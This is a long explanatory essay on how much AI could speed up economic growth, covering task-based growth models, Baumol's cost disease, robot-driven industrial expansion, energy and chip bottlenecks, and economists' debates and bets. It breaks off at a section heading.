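Mathematical results from 2026 have settled that AI can do original research, which was reasonable to doubt until recently. In September, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Genewein and colleagues list the proof among the tasks that AI can do today only at great expense. Their list also includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. If the cost of a given AI task keeps falling fourfold a year, as they conservatively estimate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

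Mathematics, however, suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof in full, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and quickly find out which ones work. They don't need a laboratory or have to wait for anything to grow or wear out. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to speed up first in easily checked work such as mathematics and software, and they distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that raise output across the economy. AI could become much better at improving its own software while its effect on most other industries grew slowly.

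Computing power could limit the feedback loop because experiments use a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments accounted for about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, with final training runs using the rest. If AI researchers multiply but the chips for experiments don't, many of the researchers may be unable to test their ideas. An attempt to estimate how far additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

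Better research decisions would produce more progress from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic of decisions about AI research made by the company's Claude models and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

This weakens the argument that AI lacks the judgement, or "taste", to direct research. But a win rate doesn't show how much computing power the better decisions would save, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Even an AI that chose experiments perfectly would still need to have some of them run.

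Outside computing, experiments take longer and more of the delay is physical. Suppose a new medicine takes twelve years to develop, with two years to find a promising compound and ten for laboratory tests, clinical trials and approval. AI that found the compound instantly would shorten the process by only a sixth. It could also find many more compounds, or better ones that fail less often in trials. But testing ten times as many would take far more patients and hospitals, and AI wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

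## How much do the tasks left to people hold growth back?

However quickly AI finds promising medicines, slow clinical trials limit how many reach patients. Economists call an essential task like this a weak link because it limits total output no matter how much firms do of everything else. Michael Kremer, whose population model appeared earlier, built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-ring seals brittle.

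Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix, a routine step in statistics, almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects the large gains to come late, because the economy first has to automate the vast majority of its weak links, the tasks that limit overall output.

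### What would free software be worth?

In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economy is a collection of tasks, all of them essential:

Y = Z × [sum of α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i done, and α_i is that task's weight in production. Z covers productivity gains that affect every task equally. The exponent contains σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully make up for a lack of another.

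Another equation describes how each task gets done:

Y_i = m_i × K_i + h_i × L_i

K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to task i, while m_i and h_i are how much of the task each machine and each worker can do. Firms use whichever is cheaper, and automation means switching a task from workers to machines. A machine can fully replace a person at a given task, but doing one task very well can't replace doing another.

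The mathematics is simplest when σ is 0.5. With Z set to 1, the first equation becomes

1/Y = sum of α_i/Y_i

Suppose a firm has two equally weighted tasks, design and assembly, and completes 100 units of each, for an output of 100. Doubling the amount of design raises output to 133, and ten times as much design raises it to 182. Unlimited design would raise output only to 200, because the firm still assembles no more than before.

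The same equation shows how much output would rise if the supply of one task became unlimited. If the task accounts for a share s of all spending, its term makes up a share s of the sum on the right. An unlimited supply shrinks that term to zero, so the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so making it free would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. Making half of the economy free would double output, and making 90% free would raise it tenfold. These figures assume σ = 1/2. For other values of σ, making a share s of the economy free multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

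| Part of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

In these results, partial automation raises output by only a finite amount as long as σ is below 1, and for software the gain is tiny. A finite gain raises the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, but it can still be very large. If output rose tenfold over 15 years, that alone would mean growth of 16.6% a year, well above the 10.7% that would repeat Britain's nineteenth-century income gain in a decade.

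Making 90% of the economy free is an extreme assumption, because workers receive only about two thirds of GDP. Most of the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free labour of every kind would triple output at first. Further gains would require building more machines.

The value of σ matters about as much as how many tasks AI can do. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and found that free cognitive work would raise GDP by 50%. Their March version uses 0.3, which cuts the gain to just under 20%. A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor attributes a value of 0.2 to Jones. That fits Conversable Economist's report of the published essay, in which replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by only 19%. On these figures, the estimated gain from making half of the economy free fell from 100% to 19% within months because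 one assumption changed.

Some evidence suggests that σ is low. Economists have estimated how easily capital can replace labour in the economy as a whole. A review by Gechert and colleagues argues for an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7 and Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits for σ because the estimates include the effect of switching tasks from workers to machines.

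Computers' share of business income also suggests that σ is below 1. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily substitute for other tasks, firms would have bought enough of it to raise its share. But none of this evidence comes from an economy in which a third of all work suddenly became free, so predicting that case from it requires a long extrapolation.

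The table also assumes that the people whom AI replaces do no other work. If AI takes over all cognitive work, which is half of all paid work, and the people who did it move into the remaining jobs and do them equally well, the number of people in those jobs doubles. With σ at 0.3, output then rises by about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain would probably start near 19% and grow as more people changed occupations.

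### Baumol's cost disease

Weak links also change prices. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that services such as live music and nursing become more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. A nurse may care for no more patients than one did fifty years ago, but hospitals have to pay enough to keep nurses from leaving for better-paid work. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

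Suppose labour is the only input, σ is 0.5, and people at first spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care. Workers can move freely between the two sectors, so they earn the same wage in both. Factory workers then become more and more productive, while carers' productivity stays the same.

| Output per factory worker | Price of care relative to goods | Care's share of spending | Total output |
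|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 76% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 91% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 97% | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100% | 4 |

The first tenfold improvement in factories more than doubles total output, but the third adds only 14%. By then almost all spending and workers are in care, so the economy can grow only about as fast as care improves. The limit is four times the original output, rather than twice, as in the earlier table, because former factory workers become carers.

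"Disease" is a misleading name for this. After the first improvement, people buy about 50% more care than before, even though its relative price is ten times higher, because they are much richer. But the example shows why dramatic progress in one industry can eventually add little to measured growth. As the industry's products get cheaper, its share of spending shrinks, and so does the effect of further progress on GDP.

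Jones and Tonetti apply this to a future in which 5% of tasks always need a person. They suggest that work such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom might need people for at least several decades. With σ at 0.3, making the other 95% of tasks free would raise output about 3.6-fold. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

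### What automation has added since 1950

If weak links matter this much, past growth should have depended on removing them. Jones and Tonetti test this with official American statistics on output, labour and capital. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and the computer, motor vehicle, retail and software industries from 1987 to 2017.

Official statistics do not record which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports on them. They told it to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens in car-making. It then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how much of each task was automated, and they averaged the estimates across tasks.

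By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks machines take over next have above-average labour costs. They base this on Moravec's observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines.

They then split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

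TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's own improvement at their tasks with any gains that affect all tasks equally. Its estimated value for private business is −0.1% a year or less. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital received 35% of income. Together, these figures give −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year, which matches actual TFP growth.

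Switching a task to a machine doesn't raise productivity right away, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. On this account, economies grow by moving more and more tasks from people to machines.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth, because the tasks still done by people would have limited growth. TFP would have risen by at most about 12% by 2023, whereas it actually more than doubled.

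The 87% figure depends heavily on σ and even more on the automation rate, and both are uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If the AI tool overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, machines would need to have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, but the paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check that the tool's answers are consistent. That would reveal random errors, but not a tendency to overestimate automation every time.

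If the estimate is roughly right, it helps explain why electricity and computers never lifted American growth above its 2% trend for long. They may instead have kept growth from falling below 2%. In slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones suggests that AI could be the next great idea that keeps growth going for a while, though he considers this the pessimistic view.

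### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop from the previous section, in which automation funds research that leads to more automation. They run the model twice, first assuming that machines keep improving as they have across private business since 1950. The second run assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and people has grown by 9.5 percentage points a year.

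If the historical pattern continues, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. For about 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines will eventually be able to do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes if machines can do every task and falls towards 0.5% a year if they can't.

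If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a simple equation like Roodman's, with the same feedback and starting growth but no weak links (tasks that hold back the rest of the economy), income would become infinite in about 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation.

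Jones's slides from May contain updated figures. Growth in the fast case now reaches 13%, in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor. The slow case has hardly changed.

In the fast case, growth is already 4.2% a year when the simulation starts in 2020, about twice the normal American rate. The actual economy was not on that path. It could still switch to the fast case later, but the dates in that case should probably be pushed later by at least the number of years since 2020. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect the real transition to mix them.

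The very long-run results deserve little weight. Suppose the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Growth in income per person then settles at

Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, and Φ (phi) measures how strongly output feeds back into more ideas and more output. The historical numbers give a Φ of 0.95. If population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is then 19% a year. With a Φ of 0.90, growth would be 9%, and with a Φ of 1 or more, it would explode. In the January version Φ was 1.40, so growth exploded even in the central historical case. No measurement of past automation is accurate enough to distinguish between these outcomes.

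The slow start is less sensitive to such changes. Income in 2060 is 19% above trend in the January version and 13% above trend in the March version, even though the two versions use different values of σ and imply very different long-run growth.

### Will AI remove weak links faster than earlier machines did?

Coey (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026) objects that the model contains little specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He was responding to the January version, in which accelerating growth added only 4% to incomes by 2040.

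One of his complaints is that new ideas in the model help with all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The historical data partly account for this, because companies had the same reasons between 1950 and 2023 and the measured automation rate of 1.7% a year already includes the results. To exceed that rate, AI would have to make research on bottlenecks more productive. The rewards for such research would also increase, since Baumol's cost disease concentrates spending on the tasks that machines can't yet do.

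Coey would also add a separate stock of "digital workers" that can grow as fast as companies invest in it. In the existing model, AI that does a person's task already counts as capital, and capital can completely replace workers within a task. Adding digital workers would therefore matter mainly if one system could take over many tasks at once. The case based on the computer industry, which the January version lacked, partly covers this possibility because it speeds up automation across the whole economy.

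Coey's strongest point is that AI could change the numbers that Jones and Tonetti take from the past, such as how much progress a given amount of research produces. In the January version of their paper, raising research productivity by a quarter increased the income gain after twenty years from 4% to 22%. Coey has not built a model, and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than working them out.

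A post on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that AI systems became general learners about a decade ago, too recently for the effect to appear in data that end between 2017 and 2023. The post predicts that by around 2030 robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person, and it attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones to that date. It also argues that growth does not require some of the tasks that resist automation, perhaps including dementia care, much as Restrepo separates supplementary work from bottlenecks.

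The data end too early to show what AI agents can do, so they can't settle the question. But the post's evidence about robots is thin. It relies partly on extending METR's results to physical work, although METR's tests measure only work on a computer. The post's claim that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human also isn't quite right, because the same mathematics applies to any essential input in short supply, including energy, which is a limit after 2030 in the post's own forecast.

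Past attempts at automation suggest that the last part of a job often takes longest to automate. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains that their job involves much more than reading scans, so automating part of it made the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could do their whole job.

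Jones thinks AI will matter much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He accepts, as does the July post, that growth could explode once machines can do every essential task. The two differ mainly on when that will happen.

### Is human checking the last weak link?

Even if AI could do every task, people might still have to check its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats this checking as the main limit on growth. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore keeps widening.

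Differences in how long AI's work takes to check could explain which AI products caught on first. People can judge a chatbot's answer, an image or a few lines of code within seconds. Checking a year-long engineering project, such as the design of a bridge, takes much longer, and some mistakes may not appear until the bridge is in use.

Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to check AI's work well. People become experts partly by doing routine work when they are young, and AI takes over that work first. Experienced professionals help train their replacements by turning what they know into data. Using AI to check other AI may not solve the problem, because the systems can miss the same errors.

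This limit is tighter for some kinds of work than for others. In mathematics, computers can check proofs, so people only need to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. Companies also don't check everything their human employees do. They inspect samples, buy insurance and hold people responsible for mistakes, and they could do much the same with AI. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory of verification but don't measure how much of it the economy needs.

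Catalini and colleagues' own theory also implies that a shortage of people to check AI's work may not slow measured growth. Competing companies have good reasons to use AI whose work nobody has checked, since they keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output grows explosively but much of it isn't what people wanted. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner, because damaging a single essential link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

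## How quickly could factories, power supply and firms change?

An AI system that could do any job would at first have few robots, a power grid sized for today's demand and firms organised around people. Output would rise only as fast as these changed. Some researchers calculate that physical production could eventually double every year. The computing power of new AI chips is already growing faster than that, but the world's electricity use would take about twenty years to double at its current growth rate.

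### Robots that build robots

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought used the term "industrial explosion" for growth in which robots build factories and more robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast such growth could be in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AI can do any job at a competitive cost and that no other technology improves.

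Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables, which show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Steel mills, for example, buy ore, electricity and machinery, and machinery makers buy steel. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry uses. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers, then calculates how quickly the whole system could produce a copy of itself if nobody consumed anything. His longer analysis, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), puts the maximum growth rate at 0.79 a year if factories run much longer hours than now, which would double output in ten to eleven months. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take about 20 months.

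This growth is faster than the earlier limit of 28% a year for the American economy, even if people saved everything, because the two economies have different kinds of capital. Much of America's capital consists of houses, offices and roads, which don't produce machines, while Binder's economy is mostly machinery, metals, construction and energy. To grow this fast if 8% of its capital wore out each year, Binder's economy would have to produce about £87 of output a year from every £100 of capital, compared with £33 in today's economy.

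The cost of robots hardly affects the result. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. Even if robots cost ten times Binder's figure and AI needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would double in just over two years at today's factory hours.

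Construction time matters more. Most factories take one to two years to build. If the economy doubled every year, it would be four times as large by the time a two-year project was finished. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months. He still finds a doubling time well under two years when he includes realistic delays.

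The United States would first have to build this economy, and in Binder's simulation of that transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in the next two. Prices of physical goods rise at first because investors outbid other buyers for machinery and builders. Actual firms would probably take longer, because in the simulation, as in GATE, an ideal planner decides what to build, and GATE's planner invested far more in AI than companies really did.

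### Chips, people and GDP

A commenter on Binder's analysis thinks advanced chips could be the bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, which addresses cost but not the commenter's concern about time. The most advanced chip factories are very complex and slow to build, and doubling spending may not double the number built in a year. Binder also assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as a human brain, and accepts that a requirement a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot until costs fell.

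Binder is less worried about tasks that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, and everyone moved into those tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. If production doubled every year, that would take just over four years. Binder expects the remaining tasks to be automated by then, but this doesn't follow from his calculation.

Binder's figures also measure physical output, not GDP. In the previous section's example of factories and care, a thousandfold rise in output per factory worker raised total output only 3.8-fold. If that rise took ten years, total output would grow by an average of about 14% a year, with more than half of the gain in the first four years. Binder's claims about machines and Jones's claims about GDP could therefore both be right.

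### How fast is the build-out now?

Data-centre construction shows how quickly industry can respond when money is plentiful, although nobody is yet building a robot economy. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its tracking also shows that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

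Power supply is growing more slowly than data centres' use of electricity. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts a 3.6% rise in global electricity use in 2026. Its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts rises of 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States.

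| | Recent or forecast growth | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power at the largest data centre | about 3.3-fold a year | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity used in China | 5.5% | 13 years |
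| Electricity used worldwide | 3.6% | 20 years |
| Electricity used in the United States | about 2% | 35 years |

Computing power can grow faster than electricity use partly because newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. These gains come from better technology, whereas Binder's calculation is about making more copies of existing machines. The 50% rise in AI data centres' electricity use is therefore probably a better guide for that calculation than the growth in computing power.

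Neither rate shows how fast a whole economy can grow, because AI data centres are still small compared with the industries that supply them. The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which would be only about 3% of the world's electricity. A small industry can double by hiring workers and buying equipment from larger ones. Most of the economy could not double at once in this way, because no larger industries would be left to supply the workers and equipment.

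The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects a 75% rise in 2026, to at least $700 billion. If their spending then kept growing by 75% a year, it would reach a quarter of today's world output in six to seven years. That is roughly what the world now invests in everything, including homes, roads and hospitals.

Borrowing may become a problem sooner, although Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four technology booms that involved large-scale construction ended in a bust. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of data centres now in service, so AI companies have not built far ahead of demand, unlike companies in earlier booms that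 ended in busts. But revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to pay for the data centres committed for the next two years.

Robot production has barely begun. Binder's simulation goes from almost no autonomous robots to tens of millions within a few years, and the machine tools needed to make them are also scarce. There is no current build rate to compare with that part of the forecast.

### What the boom is making scarce

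The clearest shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The IEA says the shortage developed within about six months and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. Computing power as a whole may also be running short. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts delays in years for turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect to electricity grids worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. They include wind and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so the queue is not all due to AI.

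Some American developers are avoiding the queue for a grid connection by building gas power stations beside their data centres. Without the grid as backup, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants by 2030, but these also need gas turbines, which are in short supply. Shortages like this can make a project more expensive without stopping it.

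It is harder to tell whether AI has raised the price of electricity itself, because the war in the Middle East has disrupted gas markets and raised generation costs in many regions. The IEA expects new data centres to raise prices where generating capacity is already tight. Where there is spare capacity, they could lower prices by spreading the fixed costs of power stations and grids over more sales. Share prices since the launch of ChatGPT suggest that investors expect AI to benefit makers of turbines and electrical equipment but not the energy sector in general.

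In these accounts, copper has so far been less of an obstacle than the equipment made from it. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead or zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne after the economy had doubled several times. Because mining is about 1% of output, he calculates that this would lower his estimate of the maximum growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77. This assumes mines can open fast enough, which would depend on permits as well as machinery.

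### Why electric factories took decades

Firms also have to change how they work, as the history of electricity shows. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The first factories to use electricity often replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft. They saved some fuel but otherwise worked as before.

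The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch off the ones they didn't need and use lighter, single-storey buildings. That meant redesigning the factory, which few owners wanted to do while the old one still made money. Electric motors spread slowly, though still faster than steam had. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899. They supplied more than half by 1919, and factory productivity rose quickly in the 1920s.

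Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how such delays distort productivity statistics, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. The firm sells 10% less, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers are producing valuable things, such as new procedures and training, but statisticians mostly don't count these as investment.

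Suppose the redesign succeeds, the ten return to their old jobs, and the firm sells 20% more than it did at the start. Measured productivity has then risen by a third from its low point. This overstates the recovery, as the earlier figures overstated the decline. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity would be almost 16% above the official figure by the end of 2017 if the hidden investment that went with computers and software were counted.

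The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of disappointing early statistics. But people can also use it to explain away almost any disappointment, since productivity would look just as weak if firms were wasting their time on AI. Evidence for a J-curve has to come from inside firms, such as what they spend on retraining or how they reassign work.

### Using AI and reorganising work

AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Binder notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. AI spread faster partly because people can use it on phones and computers they already own, while a household in 1900 that wanted electric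 light needed new wiring and a power station nearby.

AI adoption figures measure the first step, comparable to a factory connecting an electric motor to its old drive shaft. If a lawyer drafts a contract in one hour instead of four, but it then waits two weeks for the client's approval, it is completed hardly any sooner. The firm gains only if the lawyer uses the three saved hours productively or the firm changes how it handles contracts.

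Spending is somewhat better evidence of serious use. The IEA says the main AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue, so revenue per user rose by about two thirds. This probably means people and firms were giving AI more demanding work. Still, a firm can spend heavily on AI without reorganising. In an IEA survey of energy companies, lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI, and poorly organised data and security concerns also held them back. A better AI model might help organise the data, but companies would still have to decide who should have access to it.

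### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are growing extremely fast and that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. Their argument is about the next 10 to 15 years. Before picking a growth rate, they suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Doubling income in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, so they use 4–5% as a baseline, although they say it isn't a forecast. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten to reach the same income. At 30% a year, people would be 51 times as rich after 15 years.

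They argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold at once.

The first is fast automation across the whole economy. Software firms can automate quickly, but a hospital or construction company also has to change equipment, contracts and legal responsibilities.

People must also keep spending heavily on what machines produce rather than on human care or scarce land. This applies the weak-link argument from the previous section to what people buy.

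Third, firms will invest only if they expect to sell the output. If automation shifted income from workers to a few owners who spent little of it, firms might have no reason to build more factories. Binder, like Erdil and Besiroglu, answers that there is still a lot of unmet demand, and estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. However, that is only a little over three doublings, and people in poor countries would need enough income to buy the goods. After that, growth would depend on new wants or on owners who kept investing to compete with one another. A commenter on Binder's work suggested that an arms race could absorb any amount of output, which is plausible but would do little for living standards.

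The fourth assumption is that AI-assisted cyberattacks don't destroy much of what the economy gains. An attack that stopped all production for one month would cut that year's growth from 10% to less than 1%. Smaller attacks are much more likely, but firms would still have to pay for protection against them.

The last assumption, that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively, may not be necessary. Binder's calculation includes no technological progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu also found that cheap AI workers could be enough. The other four assumptions don't all have to hold perfectly either, since 10% growth is far below what either model allows. Moll and Imas are right that several conditions have to be met together, but they don't give odds for each one, so the list alone can't show that double-digit growth is "extremely unlikely".

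Moll has bet $40,000 on a related claim. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American real GDP per person grows by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession wouldn't be enough. Moll's side staked $240,000 against $60,000, so it should expect to profit only if the chance of such growth is below 20%.

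The bet doesn't settle the broader disagreement. If growth reached 12% in 2032 and stayed there, Moll would win the bet even though he and Imas would have been wrong about double-digit growth. He would lose if a single year of 15% growth were followed by stagnation, although the lasting effect would be modest.

### What would the extra output be for?

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, thinks most studies of AI and growth start with the wrong question. They estimate how much more the economy could produce, but few ask what people would want the extra output for. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, and that a problem stops driving growth once a technology has solved it.

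In the middle of the nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good artificial reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second. That is more than a 20,000-fold drop, but people don't want 20,000 times as much reading light. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, though the economy could hardly function without either. Coyle expects AI's share to shrink in the same way while trust and human relationships become more valuable.

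A technology can have a large effect while making up a small share of GDP. Electricity made refrigerators, lifts and computers possible, but their value is counted in other industries. AI could likewise add a lot to growth through new medicines or materials, even if AI companies ended up as a small part of the economy. Coyle accepts that AI's potential for discovery is immense. Her argument is strongest against forecasts that multiply today's goods without accounting for whether people want more of them. It is weakest for poor countries, where many people still lack basic goods that manufacturers already know how to make.

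### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Electricity was slow to change factories, but Binder argues that an AI worker would be more like a new employee than a new machine. A factory owner in 1900 had to redesign the building to benefit from electric motors, whereas a firm could give a capable AI agent a task in the same words it would use for a person. The agent could also help the firm redesign its work by writing training material, moving old records into a new system and testing different ways of organising tasks.

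This reply is strong for work done on computers, where much of the cost of reorganising is skilled labour. It is weaker where people have to agree to the change. A hospital may need doctors, insurers and regulators to accept a new procedure, and faster paperwork won't make them trust it. Moll and Imas also reject the comparison with adding a million new workers to the economy.

AI could speed up construction in similar ways. The IEA says AI tools can already help grid operators carry more power on existing lines. With better use of the grid and more flexible rules, up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect could do so in the near term. Much of the delay therefore comes from rules and planning, which AI could help improve much faster than anyone could build new lines. The remaining projects need new equipment. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026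 electricity report* says annual grid spending, now about $400 billion, must rise by around half by 2030 to keep up with expected demand. An industrial explosion would require far more than that.

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast about this century, but a few years could determine whether Moll and Imas are right. If AGI arrived in 2030 and production doubled over the next five years, growth would average 14.9% a year, almost exactly the threshold in Moll's bet. If slow grid connections or cautious firms stretched the doubling to ten years, growth would average 7.2%.

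## What do forecasts and the statistics so far show?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth range from less than 0.1 to almost 30 percentage points. Official figures up to the end of 2025 fit the low forecasts better. But firms were then using AI for so few tasks that even Anthropic's most extreme scenario has almost no visible effect by that date.

### Forecasts on a common scale

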